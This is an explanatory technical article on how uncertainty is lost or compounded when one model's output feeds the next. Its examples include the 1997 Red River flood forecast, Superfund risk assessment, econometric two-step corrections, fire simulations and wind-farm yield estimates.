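# Chained-model error in engineering simulation: how uncertainty is lost when one model's output becomes the next model's input

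## What a model chain is, and what its results depend on

A model chain is two or more models run in sequence, with the output of one serving as an input of the next. Hydrologists call it a cascade, and particle physicists call it a pipeline. Engineers and scientists build chains because a single model can rarely get from what they can measure to what they need to know. Separate teams usually build the models. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in industry, some of the models come from outside suppliers, and the engineers who connect the models did not write them.

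A flood forecast for a town on a river can come from a chain of three models. A weather model predicts 50 mm of rain. A runoff model uses that figure to compute how much water will reach the river, say 200 cubic metres per second at the peak. A river model uses that flow to compute a water level of 3.2 m at the town bridge. The forecasters then tell the town to expect 3.2 m, without saying that this figure depends on 50 mm of rain falling and on that rain producing a peak flow of 200 cubic metres per second.

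A *model* is a simplified representation of some part of the world that people can run and alter. An *input* is a value supplied for the case at hand, such as tomorrow's rain. A *parameter*, such as the share of rainfall that runs off the land instead of soaking in, belongs to the model and stays the same from case to case. The model's *output* is what it computes. Each model in the chain is a *stage*, and a *handoff* is the point where one stage's output goes to the next, so the river chain has three stages and two handoffs. A *plug-in value* is a single number that crosses a handoff and is then treated as exact, like the 50 mm and the 200. The *quantity of interest* is the output that a decision depends on, here the level at the bridge. The engineers Christopher Roy and William Oberkampf (2011) call it the system response quantity in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation,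 and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*.

The US National Weather Service used such a chain to forecast the level of the Red River of the North in 1997. Its software, described step by step in the agency's *Forecasting Methodology*, computed snow accumulation and melt, then runoff, then flow in the channel, then added the water arriving from upstream. A *rating curve*, which relates flow to water level, converted the final flow into a level. In late February forecasters predicted that the river would reach 47.5 feet at East Grand Forks, Minnesota, if no more rain or snow fell, and 49.0 feet (14.9 m) if a normal amount fell. That April it reached 54.35 feet. Damage in and around East Grand Forks and neighbouring Grand Forks came to about $3.6 billion.

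Forecasters had qualified their figures, but the survey team that interviewed people afterwards found that many had dropped the qualifications and were left with what the team called "a false sense of precision". According to the National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, many users took the two February figures as a minimum and a maximum. The river had equalled or exceeded the higher figure in 6 of 12 outlooks since 1980, so the chance of its doing so again was close to even. When crest forecasts followed in April, some people took the number as certain and others took it as a maximum.

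### The result for one assumed input, and the result a decision needs

Suppose the town in the first example has a flood wall 3.5 m high and wants to know how likely the water is to come over it. The river model alone can show only how likely that is if the flow is exactly 200. Even at a fixed flow, the water level can vary. At East Grand Forks in April 1997, levels at the same flow of 30,000 cubic feet per second differed by up to 6 feet, partly because ice downstream held the water back.

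To find the chance of water going over the town's wall, someone has to weight the result for each possible flow by that flow's probability. Suppose forecasters give a flow of 200 a probability of 70% and a flow of 260 a probability of 30%, and the chance of water over the wall is 2% at 200 and 40% at 260. (Real flows take every value in between, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.) The overall chance is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%, but a town that receives only the result for 200 would plan for 2%.

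In notation, let $x$ be the rain, $y$ the flow and $z$ the level, and let $\hat{y}$ be the plug-in value for the flow. The vertical bar means "given". Then

$$p(z \mid y = \hat{y})$$

is the probability distribution of the level given that the flow is exactly $\hat{y}$. This is a *conditional output*. The decision maker needs $p(z)$, the distribution of the level with all the possible flows taken into account:

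$$p(z) = \int p(z \mid y)\, p(y)\, dy .$$

The integral does for every possible flow what the sum above did for two. The distribution of flows, $p(y)$, comes from the stage before by the same rule, so for the whole chain

$$p(z) = \iint p(z \mid y)\, p(y \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx\, dy .$$

Writing it this way assumes that rain affects the level only through the flow and that the stages do not share a mistake, but either assumption can be false.

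"Unconditional" is a relative word here, because $p(z)$ still depends on what the forecasters know and which models they chose. Roman Krzysztofowicz, in *Bayesian Theory of Probabilistic River Forecasting*, argues that rational flood decisions need a distribution of the river level that is "conditional on all available information and knowledge". He models the uncertainty about the rain and the uncertainty about the river's response independently, then integrates them as above. The notation $p(z \mid y)$ is convenient, but it also omits some conditions, which makes them easy to forget. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025), a study of a chain that reconstructs particle tracks, writes each stage's distribution as conditional on the previous stage's output, the stage's own training data and its own fitted parameters.

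### Two kinds of uncertainty

The *cumulative distribution* $F(z)$ is the probability that the level will be at or below $z$. In the two-flow example, $F(3.5)$ is about 0.87, since the chance of exceeding 3.5 m is 13.4%. The *standard deviation* measures spread in the same units as the quantity. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If the level follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with a mean of 3.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, it will fall between 2.8 and 3.6 m about 95% of the time.

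*Aleatory uncertainty* is natural variation, such as the difference between one year's heaviest storm and the next year's. *Epistemic uncertainty* is lack of knowledge, such as when the roughness of a stretch of riverbed has a definite value that nobody has measured. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can only describe aleatory variation better.

You cannot tell from a percentage alone which kind of uncertainty it expresses. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) shows why this matters with two cases. In the first, a factory makes weapons of which 10% do not work. In the second, the factory is flawless but the design rests on speculative science, with a 10% chance that the science is wrong and no weapon works. A single weapon has a 10% chance of failure in both cases, but the chance that two weapons both fail is 1% in the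 first case and 10% in the second, so the risk to the whole stockpile is very different. Model chains have the same problem. If the river model's bed roughness is wrong, it pushes every forecast in the same direction, and running the model a thousand times will not average the error away.

Specialists disagree about how to represent the two kinds of uncertainty mathematically. The Council's committee used ordinary probability for both, while acknowledging that other treatments may sometimes be better. Roy and Oberkampf represent an epistemic uncertainty as an interval, without treating any value inside it as more likely than another. This gives them a pair of bounding distributions (a *probability box*) instead of the single distribution the committee would have.

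### Calibration, verification and validation

*Calibration* means adjusting a model's parameters until its results match measurements. *Verification* means checking that the model's equations are coded and solved correctly. *Validation* means measuring how far the model's results differ from experiments or observations, a difference that may or may not be small enough for the model's purpose.

People often present calibration results as if they were validation. Suppose engineers have records of ten past floods. They adjust the runoff model's one parameter, the share of rain that runs off, until the computed flows match the recorded flows as closely as possible, and they settle on 0.6. When they plot computed flow against recorded flow, the points lie close to the line where the two are equal, because the engineers chose 0.6 to put them there. If all ten floods came in wet springs, when the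 ground could hold no more water, 0.6 may be far too high after a dry summer, and the plot would not show it.

To validate the model, the engineers need a flood that they did not use to fit it. They run the model with 0.6 and compare the result with the observed flood. The National Research Council recommends such "holdout tests" but notes that validation gives direct information about accuracy only in the conditions that its observations cover. A held-out spring flood, for example, directly tests the model only for spring floods.

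The Council's own illustration is a bowling ball. The experimenters treat the acceleration of gravity as unknown, somewhere between 8 and 12 m/s², and narrow it down by timing drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m. They then predict the time for a drop from 60 m, which they held back, and the prediction agrees well with the measurement. What they want is the time from 100 m, and their tower is only 60 m tall. The committee concluded that the right degree of confidence in the 100 m prediction is still hard to state formally, for about the simplest model in physics. (The model also ignores air friction. That is fine for a bowling ball at these speeds and wrong for a basketball.)

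A good match can also come from errors that offset each other. Roy and Oberkampf, in *Simulation Verification and Validation*, split the total error of a simulation into four differences:

$$E = (f_{\text{sim}} - f_{\text{ideal}}) + (f_{\text{ideal}} - f_{\text{model}}) + (f_{\text{model}} - f_{\text{exp}}) + (f_{\text{exp}} - f_{\text{nature}}).$$

Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the computed result, $f_{\text{ideal}}$ is what the same program would give on a computer with unlimited speed and memory, $f_{\text{model}}$ is the exact solution of the model's equations, $f_{\text{exp}}$ is the measurement and $f_{\text{nature}}$ is the true value. Verification deals with the first two differences and validation with the third. If a coarse grid raises the computed river level by 10 cm and a riverbed that is too smooth lowers it by 10 cm, the model will match the gauge, but refining the grid will end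 the match. Calibration can build the fourth difference into the model. If the gauge reads low in every flood, a model tuned to it will also give levels that are too low, even though the two agree closely.

### What a stage's output is conditional on

The output of each stage is conditional on that stage's inputs, assumed scenario, calibration range, numerical resolution and model form.

Inputs come first because one model's output enters the next model as an input. Roy and Oberkampf list measurement, theory, expert opinion and "other supporting simulations" as sources of input data. Once entered, a number from another simulation looks the same as a measured one. Results depend on parameter values in much the same way. The National Research Council describes a climate model that, at its usual settings, gave 3.4 degrees of warming after 15 years of doubled carbon dioxide. When researchers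 varied six of its parameters and its starting conditions over 2,578 runs, the results spread widely around that figure.

The assumed scenario is what the users decide about the future before running the models. The Red River outlooks assumed a normal spring warm-up with a single snowmelt peak in April. They included one figure for no further precipitation and one for normal precipitation, but none for heavier precipitation like that of the blizzard on April 5 and 6.

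The calibrated range mattered even more that month. The US Geological Survey draws its rating curves from flows it has measured, and does not normally extend them beyond those flows. On April 14 forecasters predicted a peak flow of 110,000 cubic feet per second at East Grand Forks, above the range of the curve. The software extended the curve by a logarithmic rule and marked the extension on the forecasters' display, but gave no explicit warning. Over the next four days the National Weather Service raised its forecast from 50 feet to 54. It says the flow forecast had not changed, but staff had realised that the curve was wrong. A later analysis by the agency found a gap of about 3.8 feet between the level computed from the original extended curve and the actual level. It attributed 2.0 feet to the very flat channel, where the same flow can produce different levels depending on whether the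 river is rising or falling, 0.8 to bridges and 0.4 to a missed peak in the flow. The other 0.6 feet remained unexplained.

Numerical resolution is the fineness of the grid on which a computer solves the equations. Rodríguez-Rincón, Pedrozo-Acuña and Breña-Naranjo (2015), in *Propagation of hydro-meteorological uncertainty in a model cascade framework to inundation prediction*, reconstructed a 2009 flood on the Tonalá River in Mexico with a chain of weather, runoff and flood-map models. They ran the weather model at a resolution of 4 km, because the grids of about 25 km common in regional climate models are too coarse to show where the rain falls.

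*Model form* means a model's equations and assumptions. The same study ran its weather model in 23 versions, which differed in how they represented processes such as cloud formation and the land surface. Only 13 predicted the measured rainfall better than the average of the measurements would have. The researchers fed the output of the best versions into the runoff model, which they ran with six sets of parameters. They ran the flood-map model with a single setup, so their maps reflect uncertainty from the first two stages but depend on the setup chosen for the third.

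A result is valid only where all of its conditions hold, so the most restrictive condition determines where the result can be used. The National Research Council gives the example of simulating a metal rod striking a metal plate. The conservation laws in that simulation hold practically everywhere, but the assumption that the metal behaves like a fluid holds only when the impact is fast enough, so the prediction is good only at those speeds.

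### Chains in other fields, and chains with feedback

In flight simulation, engineers combine wind-tunnel measurements and computed airflow into a database of forces on the aircraft, and a second model uses the database to predict how the aircraft will move. To estimate a wind farm's yield, analysts pass wind measurements from a mast through a model of the local airflow, a model of the turbines' wakes and a curve that converts wind speed into power. Climate-impact researchers feed a scenario of future emissions into a climate model, then feed the resulting temperatures and rainfall into a model of something such as a river or a crop. In cardiology, software builds the shape of a patient's arteries from a scan, and a flow model uses that shape to compute how much a narrowing reduces blood pressure.

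All four run one way as described here, so no later stage affects an earlier one. *The uncertainty cascade in model fusion* (2017), on environmental models, counts couplings "with or without feedbacks" as cascades. Feedback is common in engineering. Air pressure bends a wing, the bent wing changes the airflow, and the new airflow changes the pressure, so engineers have to solve the two models together or pass results back and forth until they stop changing. The Red River has feedback too, since high water downstream slows the flow upstream. With feedback, engineers can't compute the integral for $p(z)$ one stage at a time, because the distribution of $y$ depends on $z$. Most of the chains in the following sections run one way.

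## How uncertainty disappears when one model passes a single number to the next

When the river modellers in the flood example receive only a single flow estimate of 200 cubic metres per second, their result leaves out the uncertainty in the flow. A short probability calculation gives the amount of uncertainty lost.

### The two parts of the variance

The *variance* is the square of the standard deviation. Let $Y$ be the flow and $Z$ the level, let $E$ stand for the average over everything that might happen, and let $m(Y) = E[Z \mid Y]$ be the average level at a given flow. The distance between the level and its overall average then has two parts:

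$$Z - E[Z] = \big(Z - m(Y)\big) + \big(m(Y) - E[Z]\big).$$

Square both sides and take the average. This produces the two squared terms and a cross term, but the cross term is zero: at any fixed flow the second bracket is a constant, while the first bracket averages to nothing. That leaves the *law of total variance*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid Y)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Z \mid Y]).$$

Imagine ten thousand possible floods, sorted into groups by their flow. The first term is the average variance of the levels inside a group, and the second is the variance of the group averages. A plug-in value puts every flood into the group with a flow of 200. With only one group, there are no differences between groups, and the second term drops out. (Strictly, the modellers get $\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid Y = 200)$, which equals the first term only if the level is about as variable at other flows as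 it is at 200.)

*Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* applies the same law to its particle-tracking chain, but labels the variance of the averages "intrinsic" to the later model and the average variance "propagated" from the earlier one. The opposite labels seem more natural, because if the earlier model's output were exact, $Y$ would have a single value and the variance of the averages would be zero.

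### Three stages in a row

For small errors, engineers can usually treat each stage as a straight line near the forecast. Say an extra millimetre of rain adds $a$ cubic metres per second to the flow, and an extra cubic metre per second adds $b$ metres to the level. These slopes are the *sensitivities* of the two later stages. Let $\sigma_x$ be the standard deviation of the error in the rain forecast, $\sigma_y$ that of the runoff model when it has the right rain, and $\sigma_z$ that of the river model when it has the right flow. If the three errors are independent,

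$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \sigma_z^2 + b^2\sigma_y^2 + a^2b^2\sigma_x^2 .$$

So each stage's variance is multiplied by the squared sensitivities of all the stages after it. For a chain of $n$ stages, where $s_j$ is the sensitivity of stage $j$ to its input, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Z_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i^2 \prod_{j=i+1}^{n} s_j^2 .$$

*Compensating for model uncertainty in probabilistic fire simulations* (2019) gives the equivalent formula for a single model with several independent inputs, and a more general version for inputs that vary together. Errors shared between stages add further terms, which can be large in wind energy.

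Now give the town a 4.0 m wall and a river that is harder to predict than the one in the earlier examples. The forecast level is still 3.2 m. Each extra millimetre of rain adds 4 cubic metres per second to the peak flow, and each extra cubic metre per second raises the water by 1 cm. The river model's own error has a standard deviation of 0.32 m. The runoff model's error is 32 cubic metres per second, which is worth 0.32 m at the bridge. The error in the rain forecast is 11.25 mm, which becomes 45 cubic metres per second of flow and then 0.45 m of water. Together they give

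$$\sqrt{0.32^2 + 0.32^2 + 0.45^2} \approx 0.64 \text{ m}.$$

We assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. If the river modellers count only their own standard deviation of 0.32 m, the top of the wall is 2.5 standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance of water going over it is 0.6%. Including all three stages doubles the standard deviation, so the top of the wall is only 1.25 standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance is about 10.6%. The risk is about 17 times higher because the tail of a normal distribution thins out very fast.

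The plug-in value can also overstate the risk of flooding. If the wall is 2.9 m high, which is lower than the forecast level, the last stage alone would give an 83% chance of flooding and the full chain 68%. In both cases, using the plug-in value gives a probability too close to 0 or 1.

Sending the standard deviation along with the forecast would fix most of this, but not all, because the 10.6% also depends on assuming a normal distribution. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) notes that researchers often equate uncertainty with variance, although infinitely many distributions share the same mean and variance. Suppose the rain comes from one storm that will probably miss the river basin. The water level might then be 2.99 m with 90% probability and 5.12 m with 10% probability. The mean is still 3.2 m, the standard deviation is 0.64 m, and the chance of overtopping is much the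 same. But the chance that the water reaches 5 m is now 10%, compared with about 0.2% for the normal distribution.

Sometimes one model passes a category to the next, and a category has no mean or standard deviation. Suppose a program classifies the soil of a river basin from satellite images and gives clay a probability of 60% and sand 40%. The runoff model computes a flow of 300 from clay and 100 from sand. If the program passes on only its best guess, the runoff model outputs 300. The probability-weighted average is 220, with a standard deviation of 98, but neither soil produces a flow of 220. For cases like this, *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) recommends passing on the probability of every category, running the next model once for each category, and weighting the results by those probabilities.

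### Errors in the average

So far, the 3.2 m forecast has been centered correctly and only its spread has been wrong. If a later stage is nonlinear, passing it a single value also gives the wrong average output.

The power in the wind goes with the cube of its speed. Suppose a weather model predicts 10 m/s, and the actual speed is equally likely to be 9 or 11, so that its standard deviation is 10%. The cube of 9 is 729 and the cube of 11 is 1,331. Their average is 1,030, while the cube of 10 is 1,000. The plug-in result is therefore too low, and the true average is 3% above it, even though the speed forecast was right on average. For a general speed $v = \bar v(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a relative error with mean zero, standard deviation $\sigma$ and a symmetric distribution,

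$$E[v^3] = \bar v^3\,(1 + 3\sigma^2),$$

and with $\sigma = 0.1$ the extra term is 0.03. For other smooth curves $g$ the approximate gap is

$$E[g(Y)] - g(\bar y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g''(\bar y)\, \sigma^2 ,$$

where $g''$ measures how sharply the curve bends, and in which direction. A curve that bends upwards makes the plug-in result too low, and one that bends downwards makes it too high. A single wind turbine does both. Its output climbs steeply at first and then stops rising once the generator reaches full power. If a turbine reached full power at exactly 10 m/s, a speed of 9 would give 73% of full power and a speed of 11 would give 100%. The average is about 86%, and the plug-in result is 100%.

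This bias grows with the square of the error, so it is small for small errors. In the cubic example, the same 10% error in speed gives power a standard deviation of about 30%, ten times the 3% bias, so the bias hardly matters for one hour's forecast. Over a year of hourly forecasts, the random errors largely cancel if they are independent, but the 3% bias remains.

### When a single number is good enough

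Plug-in values often do no harm, because variances add and a small contribution almost disappears beside a large one. If everything before the river model contributed a standard deviation of 0.10 m instead of 0.55 m, including it would raise the total standard deviation only from 0.32 m to 0.34 m and the chance of overtopping from 0.6% to 0.9%, a difference most towns could accept.

A large upstream error is harmless too if the next stage barely responds to it. A turbine already running at full power produces the same output in a 14 m/s wind as in a 15 m/s wind. A river that has spilled onto a wide flood plain rises much less for each extra cubic metre per second of flow than one still between its banks. An error can also be harmless if the design has enough margin. If the town's wall were 6 m high, it would hold on either estimate.

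But the people running the last stage can't tell whether they are in one of these cases without at least a rough upstream variance, which they don't have if all they received was "200". The same breakdown shows where better data would help most. In the river example, a perfect river model would cut the total from 0.64 m to 0.55 m, and a perfect rain forecast would cut it to 0.45 m. *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) applies this kind of breakdown to simulations that contain several fitted models. Its test case adds the outputs of two models, each with its own uncertain input. The paper refits the parts on resampled data, splits the variance of the result among them, and concludes that new data should go first to one of the two inputs and to the model that uses it.

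### Passing on the worst case

Engineers who distrust a single forecast value may pass on a cautious one instead, such as the 95th percentile, which the true value has only a 5% chance of exceeding. If every stage does this, the caution accumulates along the chain.

Take three stages whose errors are independent, equally large and simply add. For a normal distribution the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Three such allowances add up to $3 \times 1.645\,\sigma = 4.935\,\sigma$. But the standard deviation of the total is only $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma = 1.732\,\sigma$, so the final figure is 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 99.8th percentile. With five stages it would be around the 99.99th. For everything to go wrong at once is much rarer than for any one thing to go wrong. (If the stages all shared a single error, it would not be rarer, and adding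 up the 95th percentiles would give exactly the 95th percentile of the total.)

In the river example, using a cautious figure at every stage gives a level of 5.0 m, while the actual 95th percentile is about 4.25 m. A 5 m wall may be a reasonable choice for the town, but nobody made that choice. Each team chose a 1-in-20 risk, and together they produced a level with roughly a 1-in-400 chance.

A dispute of this kind arose over Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. *Risk Assessment Process and Issues* (1993), by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, describes the Environmental Protection Agency's risk assessments as a chain of three steps. Assessors evaluate people's exposure to the chemicals, evaluate how toxic the chemicals are, and estimate the health risk from the two. The agency generally assumed that people might one day live on the contaminated land.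 Critics said that such protective assumptions compounded. Massachusetts's environment department had heard the same complaint about its own clean-ups, and its *Conservatism & Uncertainty in Risk Assessment* (1992) lists it as "compounding conservativeness".

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, compared the EPA's guidance with its policy. The policy set a target range for the cancer risk that remains after a clean-up, with one in a million at the strict end. No more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a risk above the target. To apply this, the EPA told assessors to estimate a "reasonable maximum exposure". Burmaster and Harris argued that the prescribed methods and exposure figures combined so many cautious assumptions that the estimates exceeded a reasonable maximum, which led to clean-ups far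 more protective than the policy required.

The arithmetic above shows how this could happen. Exposure is a product of factors such as how contaminated the soil is, how much of it a person swallows and for how many years. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If three factors are independent and their logarithms are normal with equal spreads, setting each at its 95th percentile gives a dose that only about 0.2% of people exceed, when the policy would have accepted 5–10%. Real exposure factors don't fit these assumptions as neatly. *The impact of conservatism on risk assessments at Superfund sites* more directly varied the parameters behind the estimates of lifetime cancer risk.

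The worst case also depends on how the next stage uses the figure. A high estimate of river flow is cautious for people building a flood wall but optimistic for people planning a town's water supply. If both groups receive the same "conservative" figure with no explanation, it will err on the unsafe side for one of them.

Intervals avoid some of this because they keep both ends of the range. Du and Chen (2000), in *Methodology for Managing the Effect of Uncertainty in Simulation-Based Design*, describe two ways to carry uncertainty through a chain of engineering design simulations, counting errors in both the inputs and the simulation tools. Their extreme-condition approach gives an interval for the final output, and their statistical approach gives statistical estimates of it. For the river, if each error is limited to two standard deviations either way, the first kind of calculation gives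 a level between 1.0 and 5.4 m. The second gives a level between about 1.9 and 4.5 m with 95% probability.

Calculating the narrower range requires knowing the distributions and having grounds for thinking that the errors are independent. If engineers know only a quantity's limits, the wide interval is the justified result, though it doesn't give the probability that the water will pass 4.0 m. Du and Chen also worried that designers may settle for overly conservative designs when several disciplines have to negotiate around uncertain figures. They proposed *robust design*, which means choosing a design whose performance changes little when the uncertain quantities change. In the variance formula, this shrinks the sensitivities and leaves the errors unchanged. Widening the river channel would do this, since the level would then rise less for each extra cubic metre per second.

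### How economists correct for estimated inputs

Economists have had a correction for plug-in values since the 1980s. Their version of the problem is a chain of two *regressions*, models that estimate how one quantity changes with others, called regressors. Suppose economists want to know how much people's spending depends on the inflation they expect, but nobody recorded those expectations. They first fit a model that predicts inflation from earlier data, then use its predictions in a second model that estimates the effect on spending. The predictions are called *generated regressors*, and the usual formulas for the second model treat them as observed data.

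Adrian Pagan analysed the consequences in 1984. A year later Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, showed that the resulting significance tests are biased "even in large samples". That may seem odd, as more data normally cures sampling error. But more data shrinks the errors of both steps at the same rate, so the part that the formula leaves out stays just as large in proportion. Murphy and Topel gave a general way to calculate the right *standard error* (the estimated standard deviation of an estimate). When the two steps use separate data and each estimates one number, it comes down to

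$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta) \approx V_2 + d^2 V_1 ,$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the second step's estimate, $V_2$ is the variance that the usual formula gives for it, $V_1$ is the variance of the first step's estimate, and $d$ is the sensitivity of the second estimate to the first. This is the chain formula again, for two stages. If both steps use the same data, there are extra terms for the errors they share. Murphy and Topel applied the correction to two examples from the recent literature, and in both it had a major effect on the tests.

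Pagan also found that when a generated regressor truly has no effect, the usual formula gives a valid test of whether its effect is zero, without any correction. The second step's sensitivity to the regressor is then zero, so the first step's error does not carry into it.

The correction was slow to become routine. Hoffman (1987), in *Two-Step Generalized Least Squares Estimators in Multi-equation*, found that economists still often treated generated regressors as ordinary ones, despite Pagan's work. Software can now apply the correction. The Python package PanelBox, for example, has functions that fix the standard errors, which are too small if left uncorrected, according to its documentation, *Murphy-Topel Variance Correction*. Many economists skip the formula and *bootstrap* the whole procedure instead, which Marc Bellemare describes in *'Metrics Monday* as a common and fairly easy remedy.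 They redraw the data at random many times, repeat both steps each time, and measure how much the final estimate varies.

Engineers can't always use this correction. It covers sampling error in the first step and assumes that the first model has the right form. It also requires $V_1$ or the original data, and an engineer who gets a single flow figure from another company has neither, unlike an economist who runs both regressions.

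### A chain of heat-transfer models

Fire engineers face a similar problem when they calculate whether a wall will survive a fire. One model computes the temperature of the hot gas, and another uses the heat flowing from the gas to compute the temperature of the wall. In *Propagation of modeling uncertainty in stochastic heat-transfer simulation*, Paudel and Hostikka (2019) studied how errors travel through a chain of models in a simple system where heat moves in one dimension. They drew the inputs at random and examined how the models' own errors affected the distribution of output temperatures.

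How far the errors spread depended on how heat passed between the models and on the type of input distribution. Radiation partly corrected the errors. If the gas model runs too hot, the wall surface heats up more, but a hotter surface also radiates more heat away, so its temperature is less sensitive to the gas model's error. Model biases were the most worrying because they distorted the predicted probabilities of exceeding safety limits.

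*Compensating for model uncertainty in probabilistic fire simulations*, also from Aalto University in Finland, sets out the algebra behind this. It writes a simulated temperature $\hat T$ as the true one $T$ times a constant bias $\delta$, plus an independent random error $\varepsilon$ with mean zero:

$$\hat T = \delta\, T + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu_{\hat T} = \delta\, \mu_T, \qquad \sigma_{\hat T}^2 = \delta^2 \sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 ,$$

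where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Here the model's random error makes the simulated spread too wide, which is the reverse of the plug-in loss. The reason is that the researchers ran the model many times with different inputs. Every run contains some model error, and in the results that error looks just like real variation between fires.

The paper's example has a true mean of 31.4, a true standard deviation of 3.14, a 10% bias and a random error as large as the true spread. If the safety limit were 40, the true chance of exceeding it would be 0.3%. The random error alone, which doubles the variance, raises the simulated chance to 2.7%. The bias alone raises it to 5.8%, and the two together raise it to 12%.

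Engineers can estimate $\delta$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ from earlier comparisons with experiments, then solve for the true mean and standard deviation. *Compensating for model uncertainty in probabilistic fire simulations* applies this method to a simulated fire in a room measuring 10 by 7 by 5 m, using 100 runs that vary the fire's size, location and growth and the door's width. In comparisons with fire tests, the model's wall temperatures had been about 15% too high, with a random error of about 16%. The correction lowered the calculated chance that the wall passes 100 °C within six minutes from about 90% to 80%, and for 200 °C from about 40% to 30%.

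In Paudel and Hostikka's chain, corrections of this type removed the errors effectively as long as the properties of each model were well known. Paudel's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty management for the probabilistic simulation of the thermal resistance of fire barriers* (2020), tested the method on four kinds of problem, including a chain of two models, with the similar condition that the bias and random error must represent the model well in the situation under study. For example, a bias measured in small room fires may be wrong for a tunnel.

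## Errors that are shared between stages: forecasting a wind farm's output

The formula for the river chain holds only if the stages' errors are independent, meaning that the runoff model's own error is no more likely to be high when the rain forecast is too high. In many chains the errors are related. Two stages may use the same measurements or rest on the same assumption, or one team may have built both and tuned them at the same site. Forecasts of a wind farm's output are useful for studying this because the chain is long, lenders depend on the result, and the owners later learn how much electricity the farm actually produces.

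### Adding errors that move together

Suppose two stages put errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ into the final result, each with a mean of zero. The square of the total error is $e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2e_1e_2$. Averaged over many cases, the first two terms are the stages' variances, and the average of $e_1e_2$ is their *covariance*. It is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if they are independent. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the *correlation* $\rho$, which lies between −1 and 1. For $n$ stages,

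$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j .$$

A wind farm's yield is roughly a product of factors, so small percentage errors in the stages add. If five stages each have a standard deviation of 5% and their errors are independent, the total variance is 5 × 25 = 125 and the standard deviation is 11.2%. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, each of the ten pairs adds another 25, which raises the variance to 375 and the standard deviation to 19.4%. Ten stages would have 45 pairs, so covariances matter more in longer chains.

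A correlation of 0.5 arises if half of each stage's variance comes from a common cause. Each stage then has a shared error and a private error, both with a standard deviation of about 3.5%. The five private errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of 7.9%. The shared error is the same in all five stages, so it adds up without cancelling, to 17.7%.

### How analysts estimate the yield

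Before a developer builds a wind farm, consultants estimate how much electricity it will deliver in a year. The main result, according to NREL's *Wind Plant Preconstruction Estimates* (2016), is the net energy estimate with its probability distribution, which goes into the financing package. (NREL is the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies.)

The analysts start with wind speeds from a mast with sensors at several heights, or from a *lidar*, an instrument that measures the wind above it with a laser. The measuring period may have been unusually windy or calm, so they use a weather record that covers decades to adjust the speeds, a step called the *long-term correction*. They extrapolate the wind upwards to the height of the turbine's hub and sideways from the mast to each turbine, allowing for hills and for rough ground such as forest. A wake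 model computes how much each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, and a power curve converts speed into power. Finally, they subtract other losses, which come from turbines that are out of service (*availability*), cables and transformers, ice and worn blades, and orders to cut output when the grid can't take it (*curtailment*).

*Gross* energy is the energy before wakes and other losses. *Net* energy is gross energy multiplied by the fraction that remains after each loss. If wake losses are 8%, availability losses 3%, and electrical and environmental losses 2% each, the net energy is 0.92 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 86% of the gross. *An overview of wind-energy-production prediction bias, losses, and uncertainties* (Lee and Fields, 2021) found predicted total losses between 9.5% and 22.5% across the eight studies that gave a total.

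The upward extrapolation shows how one error enters two stages. Analysts often assume that wind speed $U$ grows as a power of height $z$, and get the exponent from two sensors on the mast:

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(U_2/U_1)}{\ln(z_2/z_1)}, \qquad U_{\text{hub}} = U_2\left(\frac{z_{\text{hub}}}{z_2}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the sensors are at 40 and 80 m and the hub is at 120 m, with true speeds of 7.0 and 8.0 m/s at the sensors. The formula gives 8.65 m/s at the hub. If the upper sensor reads 1% high, the starting speed for the extrapolation is 1% too high and the estimated increase in wind speed with height is also too large, so the hub speed comes out 1.6% too high. An analyst who treated the 1% measurement error and the 0.6% extrapolation error as independent would combine them to 1.2%, though both come from the same sensor error.

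The error then grows when wind speed is converted to energy. Lee and Fields report that organisations assume 1% uncertainty in wind speed becomes 1.6% or 1.8% in energy. The ratio ranges from about 1.5 at windy sites to 3 at calm ones. The faulty sensor therefore puts the yield estimate off by about 2.5–3% at an ordinary site.

Stages can also share errors through common assumptions and calibration. *Beyond the First Generation of Wind Modeling for Resource Assessment and Siting* (2025), a review from the Technical University of Denmark, describes the classic European Wind Atlas method. Both of the method's extrapolations use the roughness of the ground, so a forest missing from the map distorts both. The method was first developed and tested in northern and western Europe, so at a site with very different weather, several stages would be outside those conditions at once.

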